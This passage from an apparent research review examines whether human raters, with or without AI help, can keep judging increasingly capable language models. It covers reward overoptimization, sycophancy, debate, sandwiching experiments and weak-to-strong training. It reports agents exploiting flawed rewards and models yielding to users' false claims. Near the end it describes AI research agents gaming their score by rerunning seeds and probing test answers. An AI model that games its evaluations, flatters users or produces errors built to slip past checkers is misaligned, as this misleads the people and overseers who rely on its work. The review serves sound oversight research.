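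Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of n answers grows only in proportion to √(log n). A set of M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers, so it cannot support an unlimited search. The resulting limit on the gain in quality is

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

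where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can add nothing unless there is more data. When the data are the constraint, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion.

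The measured scores followed this curve closely, but the exact law is uncertain. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the scores and log M for 99.0%. When the researchers randomly flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted that model's scores slightly better. Both curves flatten quickly, and both fitted far better than a straight line or √M.

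These results make it less likely that raters could keep the gap closed by rating more answers of the same kind. Better raters might still do so, since the theory concerns the number of judgements and treats answers as unrelated, whereas a skilled person can apply one insight to many answers. Aouad and colleagues used only one language model, with 4 billion parameters, so they did not test whether larger models exploit reward models faster. They also selected or reweighted the model's existing answers instead of training it, and they name human preferences and actual training as the next steps.

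### Sudden shifts in small agents

Capability made a bigger difference in settings far from language. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic policy, dose insulin for a diabetes patient and play the Atari game Riverraid, all in simulation. They wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a true reward. There were no human raters, so the flawed reward stood in for approval and the true reward for correctness. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

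The true reward fell as capability increased for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. One traffic reward was based on average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge onto a busy highway, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars already on the highway kept moving quickly. The average speed rose, but the stopped car made no progress.

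Extrapolating a steady trend would not predict this kind of jump, which happened when a network became able to find a strategy that the reward had always favoured. A language model could in principle cross a similar threshold, for example by becoming able to invent sources that survive a quick check. The miss rate would then jump even if the raters and the reward stayed the same.

However, some of the falls in true reward depend on how that reward was defined. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They lost points because the true reward also counted the political harm of restricting people before the danger was visible.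 A judge who cared mainly about health would say the larger networks did better in both tasks. The training rewards omitted something, which is a different problem from a rater mistaking a wrong answer for a right one.

Four of the rewards caused no such fall. In one Atari task, the flawed reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. Whether greater capability lowered the true reward therefore depended on the flaw. Model size and optimization pressure could also have different effects. In an Atari task whose reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, but a larger network did not.

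In most of the environments, the flawed and true rewards were highly correlated even for agents that were exploiting the difference between them, so a high correlation gave little protection. Ratings that track the truth on a model's current outputs may therefore stop doing so under further training.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. The trusted agents were tiny, and one had only four hidden units, the elements between a network's input and output. The experiments therefore show that sudden shifts can happen, but not at what size one might happen in a language model.

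### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Perez and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that larger language models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat back the view that a user seemed to hold. The questions covered politics, philosophy and opinions about AI research, and most of them have no agreed answer.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) points the other way. The researchers asked 14 openly available models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, about 42,000 factual questions with short answers that anyone could verify. Each model answered a question first on its own, then with a user's correct opinion and then with an incorrect one. The researchers phrased the opinions in 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X".

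On average, an incorrect opinion from the user overturned about 20% of the answers that a model had got right on its own. Larger models changed correct answers less often, with most of the improvement coming between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and leveling off above that. But when a model was wrong on its own and the user then suggested a wrong answer, the model switched to the right one only about 10% of the time, with no consistent trend by size.

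Both findings can hold because the two experiments test different kinds of agreement. On a contested political question, a model can agree with the user without losing accuracy, and larger models are probably better at inferring what the user thinks. On a factual question, larger models have more knowledge, which gives them a basis for disagreeing when the user is wrong. The models also come from different periods. Developers had barely begun to measure sycophancy in 2022 and have since learned that training on suitable synthetic examples can reduce it.

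The improvement may also arise partly because more of the questions are easy for larger models. In geography, Seo and colleagues found that wrong opinions overturned 11% of correct answers to the easiest questions and 43% to the hardest. Suppose that every model abandons 10% of its correct answers to questions that are easy for it and 45% to those that are hard for it. If easy questions account for 60% of a small model's correct answers and 90% of a large one's, the small model would abandon 24% of its correct answers overall and the large one 13.5%. The large model would look more honest, although it abandons correct answers to hard questions just as often. People who asked it harder questions would lose much of the benefit.

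The wording of the user's opinion also had a large effect. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points below the models' accuracy when the user gave no opinion. The next most damaging wording lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues caution that some models may have treated "we" as a cue to continue a shared story. Claiming expertise or pressuring the model made little difference on these questions, although earlier studies had found both influential.

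This experiment comes close to one of the tests proposed earlier for the claim that more capable models learn raters' errors faster. Larger models repeated users' false beliefs less often up to about 10 billion parameters, with little change above that. But the users stated their beliefs, and the models weren't trained on those users' judgements. A model that had learned a common misconception from its raters would repeat it even if the user hadn't mentioned it, and the researchers would have counted that as an ordinary error. The experiment also didn't measure whether people would have approved the answers.

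### Persuasion and factual accuracy

A model that persuades people more easily could also make its errors more convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. They measured how far conversations with the models moved people's opinions and checked the models' factual claims.

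Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling them how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. These methods mattered more than model size, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. This is good evidence that people can find a less accurate model more convincing, and the main cause here was developers' choice of what to optimize. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models did not exploit a reward model more, although the two experiments have almost nothing else in common.

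Changing someone's mind about a policy differs from getting them to approve a wrong answer. A person may change their mind for good reasons, or believe a false statistic without changing their view of the policy. The models were also told to persuade, whereas a rater usually judges a model that was only asked to answer a question. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Current systems may therefore be more persuasive than human experts, but a comparison between AI and people doesn't show how persuasiveness changes with model size.

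### The comparisons side by side

The forecasts depend on how much human raters' miss rate changes when a model becomes, say, ten times larger, and none of these experiments measures that. For language models, there is better evidence that training and task difficulty widen the gap than that size alone does.

| Study | Range of models | Stand-in for approval | Standard of truth | Direction as models grow |
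|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 32 language models, 350 million to at least 176 billion parameters | Human verdicts, by difficulty | Known answers | More correct answers, fewer refusals, more plausible errors; no established trend in the miss rate |
| Gao and colleagues | Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion; reward models of 3 million to 3 billion | Small reward model | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Almost no effect of language model size; larger reward models withstand more optimization |
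| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Language models of several sizes | Comparisons used in training | GPT-4's preferences | Larger models rely less on length |
| Aouad and colleagues | One language model of 4 billion; reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion | Small reward model | 70-billion-parameter reward model | Language model size not varied; more comparisons help slowly |
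| Pan and colleagues | Small control and game networks, varied 100-fold to 10,000-fold | Flawed reward formula | Intended reward formula | Worse for five of nine rewards, suddenly for four |
| Perez and colleagues (2022) | Language models of several sizes | Agreement with the user's apparent view | Mostly none | More agreement |
| Seo and colleagues | 14 language models, 1 billion to at least 70 billion | Agreement with the user's stated answer | Verified short answers | Less yielding to false claims, flattening above about 10 billion |
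| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 19 language models | Change in people's opinions | Fact-checks of claims | Size matters less than persuasion training and prompting, which lower accuracy |

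## Whether raters with AI help can keep up

In most of the experiments so far, raters judged answers without help. Optimists expect AI assistance to make people better judges as models improve. This is hard to test because help matters most when a model can draw on knowledge its raters lack, and then someone else has to work out which of the raters' judgements were right.

### The sandwiching design

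In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than the people who answer health questions on Reddit had read, so it could probably have given better advice than they did, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Doctors still had more medical knowledge than the model. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts.

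In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, retrain it or use other AI tools, but they may not consult experts or anything experts have written. They stop when they are convinced the model performs well. Experts then score the result, ideally by comparing it with a model they have supervised themselves. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works the first time, which people could then use where no expert can check the result.

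Cotra agreed with a commenter that experts should not be involved in the training. A developer who wanted good medical advice could train a model on doctors' writing, but that wouldn't teach anyone how to supervise a model that knows more than doctors. Another commenter compared the problem to a business owner drafting a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract. He didn't think people had found a good solution to that problem, even after centuries.

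### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with human feedback, and published answers replaced the experts. The tasks were the specialized exam questions and short stories described earlier. After the exclusions, each task had four participants. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

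| Accuracy | Exam questions | Short stories, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, and the help closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. But it also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 of those questions, the weighted vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of these votes were correct. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

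The experiment was also easier than the situation it was meant to imitate, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the model, although their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the experiment.

A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), suggests a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. It found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, but the researchers suspect that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

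By a rough calculation, the assisted participants could have reached their score of 75% with that strategy, without ever judging the model's reasoning. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. An unaided score of 57% then implies that they know 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is about 0.57. If they accept the model's answer on all the other questions, and it is right 57% of the time, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%.

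The calculation probably overestimates the strategy's accuracy, since the model was likely weaker on the questions that people found hard. For the short stories it predicts 72%, but participants scored 77%. Participants could ask the model for quotations and look for them in the passage, which may explain the difference, but with only 100 questions it could also be chance.

If people mostly combined their own knowledge with the model's answers, the benefit will shrink as models improve. Under the same assumptions, a person who knows 43% of the answers adds 18 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, but only 4 points to that of a model that is right 90% of the time. The person adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question they can.

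Research on AI critics had a similar history. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reported the experiment that encouraged Leike, in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) described a critic trained to find bugs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that this critic outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

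### When people defer to the model

Recchia and colleagues tested AI assistance on subjects their participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that the model was right most of the time.

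Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all the model's original answers would have given 75%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

In the published counts, the model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those, so they failed to reject about 62% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have accepted about 82% of its right answers. They therefore approved about 77% of its answers, only 2 points more than the 75% that were correct. The gap was small because, although they accepted most of the wrong answers, they also rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones.

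In 40 of the 72 successes, participants used careful questioning to draw out contradictions or piece together the answer from what the model told them. Such questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. In 20 other successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false claims were consistent with one another.

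Half of the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each option. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the difference was not significant in the planned test. They did catch more of the model's errors, which matters most for the miss rate, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%.

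Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The sources participants could find in 20 minutes may also have made the wrong option look right, and the study does not cleanly separate these explanations.

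Seeing the model's answer may also have made people's mistakes more alike. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points among people who saw it, compared with 12 points among the ten who didn't. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others. Ten people are too few to be sure, but if raters who see the same AI answer make the same mistakes, taking a majority vote of more raters will correct fewer of them.

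Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the study is stronger evidence against this form of help than against AI assistance in general.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a form of AI help that worked, at least for a while. Their raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. More careful human raters provided reference labels for 1,918 sentences. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

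People were still more accurate than the fact-checker on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's judgments for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine forms of help on such sentences, using separate groups that averaged about 70 raters. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the fact-checker's verdict, which raters did not see, was right, this help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

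Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the verdict was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. They were right about 85% of the time in the first case, but did significantly worse than unaided raters in the second. The gains and losses largely cancelled out. This supports the idea that people judge better when an assistant gives them material to check without also telling them what to conclude.

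One success among nine forms of help is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.023). In the larger follow-up, raters with search results and quotations brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combined system's accuracy to 90.3%.

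That later round also showed that useful help can quickly stop being useful. Unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 difficult ones, showing raters search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse overall.

Better help for raters would also not fix most of the combined system's remaining errors. The reported figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 errors left at 91.3% accuracy were on sentences that no rater saw because the fact-checker's confidence was high. The system therefore depends on the fact-checker having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If models learned to produce errors that the fact-checker accepted with high confidence, even excellent human raters could not catch them.

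### Help with stating what is wanted

People can also supervise a model before it does the work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested this on website requirements documents, which tell programmers what to build. Their system split the job into a tree of small decisions and asked the user to choose or rank options. The user could also answer "don't know" or "don't care", and the system revised the remaining questions based on earlier answers.

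The researchers wrote a hidden list of intended requirements for each of 37 websites and counted how many appeared in the final document. With OpenAI's GPT-5, 67% appeared, compared with 50% after ordinary conversation and 48% when a coding assistant wrote the document without asking any questions. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement over the coding assistant was only 2 percentage points.

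A language model that had been given the intended requirements simulated almost all of the users, and an AI judge did the main scoring. The only human user, a hired non-expert, worked through ten cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but one person's results cannot show how people in general would do. The experiment also measured whether a document matched the user's wishes, but not whether the user would have approved a document that did not. It is better evidence that structured questions help people express what they want than that they help people notice errors.

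The study is unusual in also training the system on feedback from its simulated users. The reward penalized questions that drew a "don't care" response. In tests under the training conditions, this barely improved the documents, raising the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. The feedback concerned whether a question was relevant, which a user can judge more easily than whether a finished answer is correct.

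### One adviser or two debaters

These experiments mostly show how well people do with a particular assistant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also provides rare evidence of how results change as the models become more persuasive.

The researchers asked judges questions about short stories that the judges could not read. In a debate, two copies of a model that could see the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In both arrangements, a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story.

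To make a model more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They rated debaters with Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. Most of these tests used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser did. Greater skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent in debates, but helped wrong answers more when there was a single adviser. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so the false arguments had more room to improve.

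The falling accuracy with a single adviser matters for training on approval because it shrinks the average reward for being right. The adviser was right half the time, so accuracy equals (h + 1 − m)/2, where h is the hit rate and m the miss rate. The average reward for being right, h − m, is therefore twice the accuracy minus one. With the strongest adviser, human judges were 78% accurate, which gives 0.56. Language-model judges were 54% accurate, which gives 0.08, so training on their approval would have rewarded a model barely more for right answers than for wrong ones.

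People chose the right answer more often after a debate than with a single adviser. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time with an adviser. People who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time.

The evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger is much weaker for people than for model judges. In an additional test, Khan and colleagues used two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human judges were less accurate with both than in the main test, as expected if stronger debaters help, but the questions also differed between the tests. Judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though these were 139 Elo points apart. The results for people are in the same direction as those for model judges, but they don't show how fast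 accuracy rises with debater strength.

The human judges' mistakes suggest why persuasive debaters could help judges, while a persuasive adviser could mislead them. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, which a better debater might avoid. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge failed to get crucial evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. A more skilful adviser could hide that evidence better.

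Debate may not have the same advantage elsewhere. When Jain and colleagues showed their fact-checking raters two opposing AI arguments, the raters did no better than without help. Those raters could search the web themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the text in question and depended entirely on debaters who could quote it. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story to support a wrong answer. Their single adviser was also more hostile than an ordinary assistant, which isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

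### How far sandwiching results carry over to superhuman models

Sandwiching works only while experts are still better than the model and can score the result. Applying its findings to a model that has surpassed the experts assumes that people would fail in roughly the same ways and about as often.

Some studies make participants less capable than the model by giving them little time or withholding a text. Their results may be too optimistic about how much AI would help raters who lack the ability to understand the work. Someone who has not read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but someone who lacks the concepts to follow a proof may get no benefit from seeing the crucial line.

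Researchers also usually choose participants who are worse than the model at answering questions, though not necessarily at judging answers. In a discussion of her proposal, Cotra considered a stricter standard that requires the model to be able to outperform both the humans' own attempts at the task and their evaluations. She did not think any published work had met it by 2021.

Most of these experiments also leave out training the model on the assisted raters' approval. Suppose AI help lets raters catch 80% of a model's calculation mistakes but only 20% of its misread sources. If the model makes 80 calculation mistakes and 20 misreadings, the raters miss 32 of the 100 errors. If training on their approval changes that mix to 20 calculation mistakes and 80 misreadings, they miss 68, even though they still catch each kind of error at the same rate. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing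 this by selecting arguments to win a judge's approval, but they did not train the models on the results.

A single experiment tests only one capability gap between the model and its raters, so success is limited evidence that assistance will keep working. Failure is also hard to interpret, because better assistance might have succeeded. It would be more useful to know whether assisted raters fall behind or catch up as the model improves, which a single experiment cannot show.

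### Repeating the experiment with successive models

Researchers could get the missing comparison by repeating the experiment with several generations of models, keeping the raters and the kind of task the same. They would measure the raters' miss rate with and without AI help and plot it against how much more capable each model is than the unaided raters.

The assistant needs to vary separately from the model being judged. This invented example uses three generations:

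| Share of wrong outputs that raters approve (invented) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Assistant based on model 1 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Assistant based on the model being judged | 20% | 27% | 34% |

An assistant that never improves lowers the miss rate by 10 points in every generation, but the miss rate still rises by 15 points per generation. Upgrading the assistant slows the rise to 7 points. The help would be keeping up only if the last row were flat or falling. An experiment with model 1 alone would show only the 10-point reduction.

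Reusing the same raters is a problem because they learn. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters improved by almost 8 points between rounds. If a team tested one model each year, the raters' growing experience could hide a decline in how well people judged the newer models. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting outputs from all the models first, showing them in random order over the same few weeks, and never giving a rater the same question twice.

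Researchers could also vary the gap in ability between model and rater by having beginners, students and specialists judge the same model. This would be quicker than waiting for new models, but it would not show whether more capable models make different kinds of errors.

The existing studies cannot be joined into such a series because their tasks differed. Assisted people beat the best model result by about 10 points in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, and fell 4 points short of the model in Recchia and colleagues' first study. But the participants in the later study faced unfamiliar subjects and had two options instead of four. A real series would have to use the same task throughout, and experts would have to start far ahead of the models on it, so that several generations of models could improve before the experts could no longer score them.

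## Experiments in which weaker models stand in for human raters

A series like that would take years with human raters, but using a small language model in their place removes the wait. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak model labels a set of examples, a much stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers compare the stronger model's answers with the true ones.

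Researchers can pair any two models, so they can make the capability gap as wide as they like. They also know the right answers, because they choose tasks that people have already solved. But the results apply to human raters only to the extent that a weaker model's mistakes resemble a person's.

### How much of the gap a model recovers

Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares three scores on the same test: the weak supervisor's score, the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model's score after training on true labels, which is the ceiling.

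PGR = (score with weak labels − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model scores 60 + 0.23 × 30 = 66.9%. A PGR of 0.97 means it scores 89.1%. PGR is zero if the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and negative if it does worse.

The strong model can fall further short of its ceiling even when the performance gap recovered (PGR) stays the same. At a PGR of 0.5, it falls 5 points short if the ceiling is 10 points above its supervisor's score, and 15 points short if the ceiling is 30 points above.

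PGR also leaves out approval, though we can add it. Suppose the supervisor approves an answer whenever it matches its own label. On yes-or-no questions, approval is then the share of questions on which the two models agree. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing, so those questions add nothing to the gap between approval and correctness. Where it is wrong, every answer that matches its label is an error. If the supervisor is right on a share w of the questions, and the strong model repeats a share q of its errors,

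gap = (1 − w)(2q − 1)

Approval therefore exceeds correctness only if the strong model repeats more than half of its supervisor's errors. The invented example below uses the same scores of 60% and 90% and assumes the strong model agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels.

| Invented example | PGR 0.23 | PGR 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors repeated | 75% | 20% |
| Correctness | 66.9% | 89.1% |
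| Approval by the supervisor | 87.1% | 64.9% |
| Gap (points) | +20 | −24 |

The better model gets much less approval because it disagrees with the supervisor wherever the supervisor is wrong. A developer who saw only the approval figures would choose the worse model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model that predicts quantities outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement could also mean that the strong model is making new mistakes.

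### Three kinds of task at OpenAI

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had not yet had preference training. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks turned into yes-or-no questions, and the second was chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. In the third, the model had to predict which of two responses a human labeller had preferred, using comparisons from ChatGPT's training data.

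| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Change as the strong model grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest models | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Fell |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

The preference task is the closest to this report's question and had the worst result. At a PGR of 0.10, a model with a ceiling of 90% would reach only 63% when trained by a supervisor that scores 60%. With a ceiling of 95%, it would reach 63.5%. If recovery stayed that low, almost all of a new model's extra ability would be lost in training.

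However, the "true" label in this task was the response that the labeller preferred, which was not necessarily correct. Low recovery on this task shows that a strong model learns people's preferences poorly from a weak model's labels, but not how closely those preferences follow correctness. Many of the language benchmarks have labels that measure correctness better, but answering their questions is less like rating a chatbot's responses.

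To improve on plain training, Burns and colleagues also rewarded the strong model on the language benchmarks for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the weak labels. In effect, the training target became a mixture of the supervisor's label and the model's guess, with up to 75% of the weight on the guess. If the supervisor gave a statement an 80% chance of being true and the model leaned towards false, the target could fall to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0% = 20%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the model's guesses being good, so it would reinforce a misconception the model already had.

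For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one. This helped most when the first model was much smaller than the last. The same method helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on predicting preferences. The results give limited support to Belrose and Pope's expectation that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next.

In the preference task, the researchers first trained the strong model to predict the text of the responses, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. Also stopping the training at the best moment raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the true labels.

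### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The strong models gradually learned their supervisors' errors, so it mattered when training stopped. When the gap between supervisor and strong model was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also recommends against excessive training. Its mathematical bounds imply that the main limits come from the training objective and from the weak model, which needs to be accurate and have confidence that matches its accuracy.

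Larger models, however, copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. This goes against the pessimists' claim that more capable models learn raters' errors faster than they learn the task. The experiment is close to the test of that claim proposed earlier, but the raters were small language models rather than people.

Burns and colleagues then varied how easily the strong model could predict the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, they gave it all the information the supervisor had used, so it could reproduce the supervisor's labels. It was only a little more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the strong model was much more accurate than the labels.

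In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to the question as an opinion, then asked for the model's own view. Average PGR under plain training fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding confidence had given about 80% without the added opinion, but now gave about 5%, with a wide margin of error. The favourable results therefore depended partly on small models making mistakes that larger ones could not easily predict.

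### A search for better methods by AI agents

Low recovery could also reflect how little effort researchers had put into the training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described how AI agents at Anthropic searched for better methods. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

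Several of the agents' methods worked by using what the strong model had already learned. One first prompted the strong model to estimate which of two answers was better, using different wordings and both orders of the answers. It then estimated how reliable the teacher was on each example and used Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's estimate. For example, if a teacher that is right 70% of the time labels answer A as better, but the strong model's estimate is an 80% chance that B is better, the combined estimate for B is (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, so the label changes to B. If the strong model's estimate for B were only 55%, the combined estimate would be 34% and the teacher's label would stay the same.

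The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They report that the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but in the full account its PGR on the small models is 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. This one failed trial is weak evidence about the other methods.

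The method that had reached 0.97 carried over better to other tasks on the small models. Anthropic reports that it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding after the researchers adjusted its settings but kept its design. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The agents also gamed the score in ways beyond the two described earlier. Some repeated their training with different random starting points and kept whichever run scored best. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. However, the result on mathematics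 suggests that most of the improvement was real.

A forecast based on the PGR of 0.23 would have been far too pessimistic for these two models, because much of the shortfall came from the training method. But the agents found the better methods by checking their progress against true labels, which nobody would have for work beyond experts' abilities. So far the methods have transferred well to mathematics and partly to coding, but not measurably to a production model.

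### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

As models improve, people will ask them about subjects their raters know less well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training weak models to classify ordinary photographs and then having them label photographs degraded in 19 ways. In 11 of the 19 cases, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak model that supplied them.

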